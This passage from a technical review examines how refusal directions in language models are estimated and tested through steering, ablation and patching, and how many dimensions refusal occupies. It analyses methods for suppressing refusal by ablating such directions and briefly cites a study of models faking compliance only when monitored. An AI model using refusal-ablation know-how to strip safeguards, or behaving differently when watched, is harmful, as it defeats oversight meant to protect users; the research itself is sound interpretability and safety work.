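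*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* selects directions by a proportion of this kind, the refusal rate on harmful prompts under ablation, but considers only one candidate per layer. In a model with 32 layers, it uses only the first 80 per cent, which leaves 26 candidates and a maximum excess of about 0.18. Arditi and colleagues had more candidates but ranked them by average log-odds, which can separate directions that would tie if ranked by the number of refusals out of 32 prompts. Such ties are common when refusal rates are near 0 or 100 per cent. For example, if 160 independent candidates each had a true refusal rate of 10 per cent under ablation, five or six of them would score exactly zero.

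Testing the chosen direction on new prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, removes the excess from the reported result. A researcher can also fix the layer in advance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* extracts its refusal directions at set fractions of the model's depth (0.36, 0.625 and 0.75). This avoids the need for selection but may miss the best layer.

### How stable steering vectors are in practice

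Early work on steering usually reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) examined how the effects varied. It found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model, and that for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt could make a vector fail.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) estimated steering vectors for Llama-2 7B on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied so much that sampling noise hid any differences between prompt formats. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated estimates had cosine similarities above 0.99.

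*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer study of the same datasets, compares steering vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs of activations with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs, using 25 random subsets of each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the cosines are somewhat too high. Corrected for this overlap, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.93 with the true direction, or an angle of 22° instead of 18°. If a dataset only just reached 0.95, the directions estimated from two independent samples of 200 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.89. The figure of 0.99 is therefore plausible only for datasets that converge much faster, or for samples that overlap.

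A steering vector can be estimated accurately and still steer unreliably. More prompts reduce the error of the average but not the spread of the individual differences around it. In a dataset that just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs, the difference for a single pair typically has a cosine of only 0.2 with the true average, an angle of 78°. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on datasets whose individual differences agreed more closely with the steering vector. Overall, steering moved the model's answer in the wrong direction on about a third of test examples, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent between datasets. In the longer study, vectors for the more steerable behaviours also converged faster. A low split-half cosine can therefore be a sign that the behaviour is hard to steer, as well as that the sample is too small.

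Changing the prompt format moved the vectors more than resampling did. The seven formats tested differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Vectors from the same questions in different formats had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 with each other, or angles of 86° to 31°. On average, vectors from all seven formats steered in the intended direction about equally well.

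Joad and colleagues saw a similar insensitivity for refusal in Gemma-2 9B, where using up to 128 prompts per category instead of 32 changed refusal rates under steering by at most four percentage points. This is weak evidence that the direction was accurate, because directions with cosines near 0.5 also had similar effects on refusal rates in the same study. The stability of the direction therefore needs to be checked separately from the stability of the behaviour.

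Newer measurements also show that directions vary less between samples of prompts than between settings. The average cosine of 0.94 between refusal directions in *RAS* corresponds to an error of about 14° if the five sets of prompts are independent, and the ten pairwise cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.04. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors for different cues in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while the fourth was unrelated. Smaller models showed no consistent alignment. Some of the difference between vectors may arise because each was extracted at its own layer.

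Even an accurately estimated vector can have the opposite of its intended effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied differences of means at the outputs of attention heads, for five concepts in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the vectors separated positive from negative texts very well, yet adding them consistently made the model express the concept less. Sampling error does not explain this, because the two groups' means clearly determine such a vector's direction. The researchers devised a test that predicts the reversal from activations in later heads, without generating text. Flipping the sign of the vectors it identified improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

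## Testing a recovered subspace by intervention

Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal direction by adding it to the model's activations and by ablating it, and many later studies have done the same. A direction that passes both tests has some influence on refusal. But quite different directions can pass, and a difference of means can pass almost automatically.

### What addition and ablation measure

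Suppose that the log-odds of refusal are a linear function of the activation, $w^{\top}x$ plus a constant, so that $w$ points along the read-out direction. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Without intervention, the average log-odds of the two classes differ by $w^{\top}\delta$. Adding a vector $v$ raises the log-odds by $w^{\top}v$ on every prompt. Ablating a unit direction $d$ turns $x$ into $x - d(d^{\top}x)$, so the mean difference becomes $\delta - d(d^{\top}\delta)$, and the read-out difference becomes

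$$w^{\top}\delta - (w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\delta).$$

Ablation therefore removes an effect equal to how strongly the later layers respond to $d$ multiplied by the distance between the class means along $d$. The effect of adding $d$ depends only on how strongly the later layers respond to it.

In the two-dimensional example, $w=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(1,2)$, so the read-out difference is 1 before ablation. The unit vector along the central direction is $d=(0.894,\,0.447)$, which gives $w^{\top}d = 0.894$ and $d^{\top}\delta = 1.789$. Ablation subtracts their product, 1.6, from the difference, leaving −0.6.

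| Direction | Read-out difference after ablation | Change in read-out per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-shift, (1, 2) | 0 | 0.447 |
| Central, (1, 0.5) | −0.6 | 0.894 |
| Read-out, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| At right angles to the mean shift, (2, −1) | 1 | 0.894 |
| At right angles to the read-out, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Ablating the mean-shift direction has exactly the same effect as ablating the read-out direction, although the two are 63.4° apart, so successful ablation does not identify a direction. Ablating the central direction overshoots, leaving harmful prompts with a lower average score than harmless ones. A researcher who looked only for the largest drop in refusals would prefer the central direction to the read-out direction.

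Adding a unit vector distinguishes the three directions, but this test is also limited, because it does not show whether the class means differ along a direction. They do not differ along $(2,-1)$, yet that direction moves the read-out as much as the central direction does. The model would respond to a change along $(2,-1)$, but harmful prompts do not produce one on average.

The outcome of both tests follows from algebra when the vector is the difference of means, $\delta$. Projecting out $\delta$ removes the difference in average score between harmful and harmless prompts for every linear read-out $w$. Adding all of $\delta$ to harmless prompts gives them the average score of harmful ones, also for every $w$. $\delta$ would therefore pass both tests even if half of it came from a difference in topic. The tests do show that the activation at the chosen layer and token carries the signal,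 and that the linear approximation is good enough for an intervention of that size. To learn about the direction, researchers have to compare vectors of equal length. A vector as long as $\delta$ but along the read-out direction would raise the read-out by 2.24, while $\delta$ raises it by 1.

The formula also describes only the gap between the classes. Suppose the harmful mean is $(4,3)$ and the harmless mean is $(3,1)$. Ablating the mean-shift direction moves both to $(2,-1)$, where the read-out is 2, below the harmless prompts' original 3. With other means, ablation could push both classes above the threshold for refusal. Setting the component along $d$ to its harmless average instead of to zero avoids this shift and, in the example, puts both means at $(3,1)$.

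### When a part has more effect than the whole

The same product governs activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt and replaces all or part of an activation with its value from another prompt. Patching only the component along $d$ changes the output by about $(w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\delta)$, where $\delta$ is now the average change between the paired prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if all pairs share one read-out direction, the mean-shift and read-out directions both have, to first order, the same effect as patching the whole activation. Every direction strictly between them has a larger effect. The largest possible ratio is

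$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the mean-shift and read-out directions. At 63.4° the ratio is 1.62. The central direction reaches 1.6 because it lies close to the halfway point, which explains the −0.6 in the table.

This effect can be larger in real models. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, which allows patching one direction to move the answer up to 3.3 times as far as patching the whole activation. Methods that train a direction to change the output find directions with this larger effect. For example, distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace whose patching produces the other prompt's answer. On film reviews in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a DAS direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole final activation. Most of the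 excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole activation instead of producing the largest effect.

They conclude that a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept. Their tasks covered grammar, sentiment and facts in models without chat training, so the size of the excess for refusal is unknown. But the reasoning applies to optimised refusal directions, because these are also found using a loss that rewards effective interventions.

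### The dispute over dormant pathways

An intervention can succeed through a unit that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units. The hidden activation is $(x,0,x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would change the output if it were not.

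Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, changes the hidden activation to $(3,2,1)$ and the output to 5. Patching the third unit, which normally carries the signal, would give the same output. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the second unit, where it affects the output.

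The null-space argument about steering vectors does not apply to patching and ablation. When a researcher adds a fixed vector, any part of it that later layers ignore has no effect. Patching and ablation also depend on the activation's projection onto the direction, so a part of the direction that later layers ignore can still determine how large a change they make.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names. Patching this direction in the MLP of layer 8 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Patching the MLP's whole activation slightly increased the preference. They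 even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The results differed in the residual stream, where researchers usually look for refusal directions. A trained direction there reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, and removing the part that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads lowered this figure to 127.5 per cent. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because all the output of earlier layers at a token must pass through it. But Tanyel and Ayvaz note that this direction also had a larger effect than the whole residual activation, which reduced the preference by 123.6 per cent.

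Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for such cases also rejects good directions. In the small network, the correct direction is clearly that of the third unit, $(0,0,1)$. Removing the part that the output weights map to zero leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction appears to lose most of its effect.

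That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. The vector restores the output to 5 when it is scaled to length one. But so does the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because the network has a single output and both directions leave a remainder along $(0,2,1)$. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in the small network. In GPT-2, the MLP's output weights respond to 768 dimensions instead of one, so the test can give different results for different directions.

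Wu and colleagues regard the MLP direction as a failure to find any relevant structure, because it changed which name GPT-2 preferred in only 4.2 per cent of cases. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that accounts for nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction might not work for any other fact.

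Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. That fairly describes what the intervention can make the network do, but it doesn't show how the network normally works, because patching the MLP's ordinary activations as a whole did not produce the effect.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but influences behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, then switched the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, when the pathways drove individual units outside their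 normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of successful distributed alignment search (DAS) interventions worked mostly through the planted pathways.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions known to carry the signal. The low rates are not conclusive, because the detector is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. Checking that the changed activation stays close to natural ones didn't help, because on the pronoun task, successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

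### Orthogonal directions can still interact

If two unit directions $r$ and $v$ are orthogonal, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged, since $r^{\top}(x - vv^{\top}x) = r^{\top}x$. This is guaranteed only at the layer where $v$ is ablated. Suppose the activation is $(2,1)$ and the next layer adds 1.5 times the first coordinate to the second, which gives $(2,4)$. Ablating the first coordinate before that layer gives $(0,1)$, so the second coordinate is 1 instead of 4. Ablating the second coordinate leaves the first unchanged.

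Wollschläger and colleagues found that the difference-of-means direction and their orthogonal refusal direction interact in Gemma 2 2B. When they ablated either direction, the other's cosine similarity with the activations on 128 harmful prompts fell in later layers. Finding a second, orthogonal direction that controls refusal therefore does not show that the model has a second refusal mechanism, because both directions may act through the same later computation.

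They propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }v},\, r\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }r},\, v\big),$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\text{without }v}$ is the activation when $v$ is ablated throughout the model. To find such directions, they added a term to the loss that penalises changes in these cosines. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced a direction that controlled refusal while it and the difference of means barely affected each other. The effect on refusal tended to weaken as they required independence from more and more earlier directions, but it stayed above that of random vectors.

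The cosine is a slightly awkward measure because ablation also shortens the activation. If $x=(2,1,2)$, ablating the first coordinate leaves the second at 1, but the cosine between the second axis and the activation rises from 0.33 to 0.45. Two directions can therefore fail the criterion even if no later layer connects them. Comparing the components $r^{\top}x$ directly would avoid this problem, although the change in cosine from shortening is small when the ablated component is a small part of the activation.

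### Detecting a behaviour without controlling it

A direction that detects a behaviour well can still move the model away from that behaviour when added to its activations. Suppose that the later layers in the two-dimensional example respond to the second coordinate minus the first, so $w=(-1,1)$. The read-out is still 1 higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and the central direction is still the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.84. But a unit step along the central direction lowers the read-out by 0.447, while a unit step along the mean shift raises it by 0.447. Ablating the central direction widens the read-out gap between the classes from 1 to 1.8. A similar effect may explain why Bajwa and Poesio's two deception directions, estimated from the same data, moved the model's judgement in opposite ways.

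Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in attention heads, which shows that this can happen even to differences of means. For each model and concept, including refusal, they took the heads whose vectors separated the two classes well and steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths. They discarded strengths that degraded the output, chose the three most strongly inverted vectors on validation questions and measured them again on test questions. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's score for wealth-seeking fell steadily as the steering strength increased.

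This is an average effect across questions, whereas Braun and colleagues saw ordinary steering vectors have the opposite of their intended effect on individual examples. Torop and colleagues predict inversion from the sign of the later heads' response. They tested this on 90 vectors, half of them inverted, and classified 82 per cent correctly. They selected these vectors for their strong effects, so the study does not show how common inversion is among all heads.

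In the linear model, a difference of means $\delta$ from the residual stream can't have the wrong sign if the model refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, because $w^{\top}\delta$ is the average difference in refusal between the two classes. A single head's contribution can still be negative when other heads outweigh it. The guarantee for the residual stream does not cover probes, or directions whose effect depends on other tokens or on strong nonlinearities.

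### A test protocol

A convincing test needs several checks, because each intervention can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the claimed direction.

| Check | Sign of failure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control: a direction already known to change refusal | It has no effect | The set-up cannot detect an effect, so a null result means little |
| Held-out prompts, some from a new source | The effect shrinks | The researcher selected a lucky candidate, or the direction reflects the original dataset |
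| Random and matched directions of the same length | They have similar effects | Any change of that size, or of that general kind, alters refusal |
| Addition and ablation | Only addition works | The model can respond to the direction but does not normally depend on it, or another copy of the signal remains |
| Addition and ablation | Only ablation works | Ablation damages the model, or acts at layers where the researcher did not test addition |
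| Dose curve with both signs | Both signs have the same effect, or only very large doses work | The intervention disrupts the model in general |
| Patching the whole activation and the remainder | The direction has more effect than the whole, and the remainder has the opposite effect | The direction combines what differs between prompts with what the model responds to |
| Harmless tasks | Accuracy or fluency falls along with refusal | The direction carries other functions too |
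| Several judges of refusal | They disagree | The intervention changes the wording more than the decision |

Researchers should use separate sets of prompts to compute the direction, choose its layer and measure its final score. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) used 256 harmful prompts to compute directions, 463 to select model components and 512 for testing, but they chose the layer by its score on the test prompts, which probably makes that score a few points too high. The test prompts should also cover every situation to which the claim applies. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tests ablation on harmful requests and on harmless requests that come with an instruction to refuse everything. If ablating a direction reduces refusal only on the harmful requests, the direction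 may carry safety refusal but not refusal in general.

Random directions are a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, ablating one removes on average only 1/4,096 of the read-out difference. Adding one typically moves the read-out 1/64 as far as adding the read-out direction, so even a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the read-out direction would have about six times the effect of a random one. Random directions are still useful for detecting general damage. Testing at least 19 of them also allows a simple significance test, since a recovered direction no different from 19 random ones would have the largest effect only one time in 20.

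A more demanding test uses a matched control, a direction of the same length that is learned from the same kind of data but captures a different property, such as topic. *PRISM* (2026) studied whether models comply only because they are being monitored. Adding a direction for this supposed faking raised a Llama model's compliance by 7.4 percentage points per unit of strength, but adding a control direction learned only from refusals raised it by 11.3 points. The first increase is therefore weak evidence of faking.

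Another control is to intervene on everything except the claimed part. Siu and colleagues did this for the components they thought assembled the refusal direction. Intervening on only the components they had not selected had almost no effect in Gemma-2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, but it had a success rate of 34.6 per cent in Qwen3 4B, so the selected components did not contain the whole mechanism there. The equivalent for a subspace is to patch the rest of the activation. In the two-dimensional example, patching the central direction has an effect of 1.6 and patching the rest has an effect of −0.6, which is negative because patching the central direction overshoots.

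Intervention strengths are easier to compare between models when expressed as fractions of the activation's typical length. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used this scale to study how models decline questions they can't answer. Kazei estimated three directions in Qwen3 1.7B, one each with a probe, a sparse autoencoder and optimisation. The directions were 50° to 81° apart, but adding any one of them at a strength no greater than the activation's own length made most wrong answers begin like refusals. The optimised direction needed the least strength and the probe direction the most. Testing only one large strength would have hidden this difference.

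Random directions had no such effect at these strengths, but one disrupted refusals when it was longer than the activation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for harmful requests. Its directions for different kinds of refusal have almost identical effects at high strength, but at moderate strength the safety-related directions increase refusal faster than the ones for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

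To check ablation for side effects, researchers can measure accuracy on harmless tasks and confirm that the model still answers harmless requests normally. Adding a refusal vector is meant to make the model refuse harmless requests, so side effects have to be measured elsewhere, for example on next-token predictions for neutral text. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, also measures perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. A sharp rise suggests that replies are becoming incoherent, which a simple count of refusal phrases would miss.

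*Angular Steering* scores replies by matching refusal phrases and with two classifiers of harmful content. Kazei's results show that the choice of scoring method can matter a great deal. At the largest dose of the probe direction, all 30 replies that were originally wrong answers began like refusals, but a judge that read the full replies counted only 30 per cent as refusals. The rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing any activation, gave about the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control the first word, and what follows depends on how the model normally continues from it. Measuring only the log-odds of the first token would have suggested almost complete control of refusal.

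## Deciding how many dimensions the behaviour has

A researcher who recovers several directions has to decide how many to keep. If the directions are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix $M$, then with unlimited data $M$ would have as many nonzero eigenvalues as the subspace has dimensions. Sampling noise makes the remaining eigenvalues nonzero too, so the researcher has to judge how many eigenvalues are larger than noise alone would produce.

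The count also depends on the choice of $M$. With two labels, sliced inverse regression returns one direction however many dimensions refusal has, so that result is not evidence that refusal is one-dimensional.

### Eigenvalue gaps and sequential tests

The simplest rule is to plot the eigenvalues in decreasing order and keep those before the largest drop. This can fail when the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. If the eigenvalues are 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the largest drop comes after the first, whether measured as a difference or a ratio, so the rule keeps only one dimension even though the second and third eigenvalues are about ten times the fourth. Refusal often has one dominant direction, so the rule will tend to give too few dimensions for it.

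Gaps can also vanish when there are few prompts per dimension. In *Order Determination for Spiked Type Models*, Zeng and Zhu (2022) study how many dimensions can be identified when the dimension of the matrix grows in proportion to the sample size. Suppose activations have variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. By a standard result from random matrix theory, the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of 256 samples spread from about 9 to 25, and a direction with a larger true variance stands out from this range only if its variance exceeds 5. In 50 dimensions, with the same sample size, the threshold is 1.44, which is a good reason to reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components first.

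Sequential tests can replace the visual judgement. The researcher tests whether the true dimension is 0, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first value that the test does not reject. Li's 1991 paper on sliced inverse regression gives such a test for normally distributed data. With $m$ coordinates and $h$ slices, the statistic for testing dimension $k$ is the number of prompts times the sum of all but the $k$ largest eigenvalues. If $k$ is the true dimension, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(m-k)(h-k-1)$ degrees of freedom.

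Suppose a researcher rates 256 prompts on five levels of harmfulness and keeps 20 principal components. For $k=1$ there are 57 degrees of freedom, so noise alone makes the remaining eigenvalues add up to about 0.22. The test rejects a single dimension at the 5 per cent level if they add up to more than 0.30. With two labels, there are zero degrees of freedom because there is no second eigenvalue to test.

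Luo and Li (2017), in *On order determination by predictor augmentation*, point out that a sequential test gives an interpretable p-value for each dimension, but that statisticians have to derive the test's distribution again for each new method. *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for subspace dimension* derives it for sliced inverse regression and principal component analysis, among others. Information criteria, which subtract a penalty for each extra dimension, have the same form for every method, but they usually have tuning parameters whose best values depend on the model.

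A test at the 5 per cent level also overestimates the dimension about one time in 20, however large the sample. With enough prompts, it will detect dimensions too weak to matter for refusal.

### Stability under resampling

Another approach is to keep only directions that reappear in new samples. Ye and Weiss (2003), in *Using the bootstrap to select one of a new class of dimension reduction methods*, draw bootstrap samples from the data and compute the leading $k$ eigenvectors for each. If the columns of $B_k$ are the eigenvectors from the original sample and those of $B_k^*$ are the eigenvectors from a bootstrap sample, the variability is

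$$f(k) = \text{average of } 1 - \big|\det(B_k^{\top}B_k^*)\big|.$$

The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the cosines of the principal angles, so it is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if any principal angle is 90°. When $k$ exceeds the true dimension, noise determines the extra eigenvectors, so they change from one sample to the next. Ye and Weiss therefore choose the largest $k$ before the variability jumps.

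Equal eigenvalues can make $f(k)$ jump before $k$ reaches the true dimension. In *Combining eigenvalues and variation of eigenvectors for order determination*, Luo and Li (2016) prove that $f(k)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ when the $k$th eigenvalue is larger than the next one, but does not shrink towards zero when the two are equal. So if the first two eigenvalues are equal and larger than the third, $f(1)$ is large even though $f(2)$ is small.

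Their solution, the ladle estimator, adds the variability to the size of the next eigenvalue:

$$g(k) = \frac{f(k)}{1+\sum_i f(i)} + \frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{1+\sum_i \lambda_{i+1}}.$$

The first term is large when $k$ is too large, and the second is large when $k$ is too small, so the estimate is the $k$ that minimises $g(k)$. When there are more than ten coordinates, Luo and Li search only up to $m/\log m$, which is 12 for $m=50$. The table shows an illustrative case with two equal leading eigenvalues.

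| $k$ | Next eigenvalue, $\lambda_{k+1}$ | Variability, $f(k)$ | $g(k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The variability jumps at both $k=1$ and $k=3$, but $g$ has a clear minimum at 2.

The constant 1 in the second denominator makes the result depend on the units of $M$, so Luo and Li's description of the combination as scale-free and in need of no tuning is not quite right. If every eigenvalue in the table were a thousand times smaller, $g(0)$ would be 0.0015 and $g(2)$ would be 0.012, so the estimate would be zero dimensions. Sliced inverse regression avoids the problem because whitening keeps its eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Gradients have no natural scale, so a researcher who applies the ladle estimator to an average gradient outer product should first divide the matrix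 by its largest eigenvalue.

Luo and Li's later method, predictor augmentation, needs no bootstrap. It adds several coordinates of artificial noise to each data point and recomputes the eigenvectors. An eigenvector for a real dimension gives almost no weight to the artificial coordinates, while one from noise spreads its weight over both real and artificial coordinates. In all their examples, this method was more accurate than the ladle estimator. A researcher would have to whiten activations first so that the artificial noise resembles the real noise.

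The split-half rule is stricter and easier to explain. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, looked for directions that change when a model expresses the same judgement differently, for example as "A" instead of "Yes". They estimated the subspace on two separate halves of the data and kept the largest dimension at which every principal angle between the two estimates had a cosine of at least 0.95. The median over 14 combinations of model and dataset was eight dimensions. But changes of answer format alone gave 6.4 dimensions on average, and negated questions alone gave 2.9, so the count depended on what they varied in the prompts.

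The rule's result also depends on the number of prompts. For a difference of means, a cosine of 0.95 between halves requires about 1,220 prompts per class if $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is 16, and 110 to 220 at the lower ratios implied by the refusal measurements on Gemma-2 9B. With fewer prompts, the rule can return zero dimensions even though one exists. Projecting the activations onto 20 fixed dimensions and keeping all 20 always gives cosines of 1, so the rule also needs an upper limit well below 20.

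*Determining number of factors under stability considerations* (2024) supports this kind of rule by proving that criteria based on instability find the correct number of factors in large samples. But a stable dimension may be irrelevant to the behaviour if, for example, it reflects a difference in topic. *Sliced Inverse Moment Regression Using Weighted Chi-Squared Tests for Dimension Reduction* (2008) notes that an estimator with lower bootstrap variability is not necessarily better.

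### Steering dimensionality

A researcher can also count dimensions by their effect on the model. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines a behaviour as $t$-dimensionally steerable if control over it never falls as the subspace grows to $t$ dimensions, then levels off beyond that. The study measures control under both addition and ablation, as the share of replies that are coherent and show the intended change.

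The researchers tested Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B with subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions. For refusal on safety grounds, they computed activation differences from 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. They then extracted the subspace in three ways: as cluster means, as singular vectors, or as principal components after subtracting the average difference. For refusal in general, they used 200 harmless requests, each with one reply that refuses and one that helps.

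One dimension was enough for safety refusal in both models. In Qwen, the first direction from any of the three methods worked, while in Llama only the first directions from the cluster means and the singular vectors did. For general refusal, even five dimensions were not enough. In Llama, control by addition with cluster means levelled off after three dimensions, but ablation remained ineffective. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals but also made the replies incoherent. The safety subspace did little to suppress refusals when the model was instructed to refuse everything.

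The contrast between the two kinds of refusal is plausible, but the failure with five dimensions may come from the estimation method. The directions for general refusal came from activations at the last token of a finished reply, when the model had already refused or helped, whereas the safety directions came from the end of the request, before any reply. The general refusal directions may therefore describe text that contains a refusal and miss what leads the model to refuse.

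Small gains from extra dimensions would also have been hard to detect. Each test used 50 requests with three sampled replies per request, so the standard error of a score could be as large as four to seven percentage points, depending on how much the three replies agree.

Adding directions to the activations can't show that a behaviour needs more than one dimension, because adding $k$ directions with fixed strengths is the same as adding one vector, their weighted sum. The researchers chose the strengths once, on validation prompts, so a larger subspace only gave them more vectors to choose from.

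Ablation can show that one direction is too few, but removing refusal by ablating one direction is weak evidence of how many directions the later layers read. Ablating the difference of means makes the two classes' averages equal on every linear read-out, so it would succeed even if refusal depended on ten read-outs. It would fail only to the extent that individual prompts, or categories of harm, shift the activations in directions of their own.

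### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues found more dimensions by looking for many directions that each work alone. They searched for a concept cone, which consists of all sums $\sum_i s_ib_i$ of orthonormal basis vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ with non-negative weights $s_i$ that are not all zero. The weights are non-negative because $b_1$ and $-b_1$ have opposite effects when added to the activations. The search extended their gradient-based method from a single direction to a basis. At each step they computed the loss on the basis vectors and on random directions from the cone, then made the basis orthonormal again.

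They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they ablated 256 random directions from it, one at a time, and measured how each ablation affected refusal. The weakest directions had much less effect as the dimension grew, especially in smaller models such as Gemma 2 2B, where the decline was marked at five dimensions. Adding most directions still induced refusal, even in cones where ablating some directions no longer suppressed it. The dimension of a cone therefore depends on which test its directions have to pass and how small an effect is acceptable.

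For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also sampled several directions from a cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. The result improved as the cone's dimension increased to four, then levelled off. They suggest that the model has no larger cone, but mention that the search may have failed to find another basis vector. They trained all the directions on the same target replies, which could have prevented them from finding others.

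### How large a cone one read-out direction allows

A cone of several dimensions need not mean that the later layers read several directions. Suppose that the log-odds of refusal are $w^{\top}x$ plus a constant, where the activation has six coordinates, and let

$$w = (1,1,1,1,1,2), \qquad \delta = (1,1,1,1,1,-2).$$

The read-out differs between the classes by $w^{\top}\delta = 5-4 = 1$. Ablating a unit direction $v$ reduces this difference by $(w^{\top}v)(v^{\top}\delta)$. For each of the first five axes, both factors are 1, so ablating any one of them removes the whole difference. A unit vector $v$ with non-negative weights $s_1,\dots,s_5$ on these axes reduces the difference by $(s_1+\dots+s_5)^2$, which is at least 1 because the squares of the weights add up to 1. Adding $v$ also raises the read-out by at least 1. The five axes therefore span a five-dimensional cone in which every direction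 passes both tests, although the later layers read only the single direction $w$.

Such a cone requires the read-out direction and the mean shift to be nearly orthogonal. Let $\hat w$ and $\hat\delta$ be $w$ and $\delta$ scaled to length one, with a positive cosine $c = \hat w^{\top}\hat\delta$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the span of the basis. Suppose that ablating each basis vector removes at least the whole class difference, so $(\hat w^{\top}b_i)(b_i^{\top}\hat\delta) \ge c$. Adding up these $N$ inequalities gives

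$$Nc \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat w^{\top}b_i)(b_i^{\top}\hat\delta) \;=\; \hat w^{\top}P\hat\delta \;=\; \tfrac14\lVert P(\hat w+\hat\delta)\rVert^2 - \tfrac14\lVert P(\hat w-\hat\delta)\rVert^2 .$$

Dropping the subtracted term can only increase the right-hand side, and a projection never lengthens a vector, so

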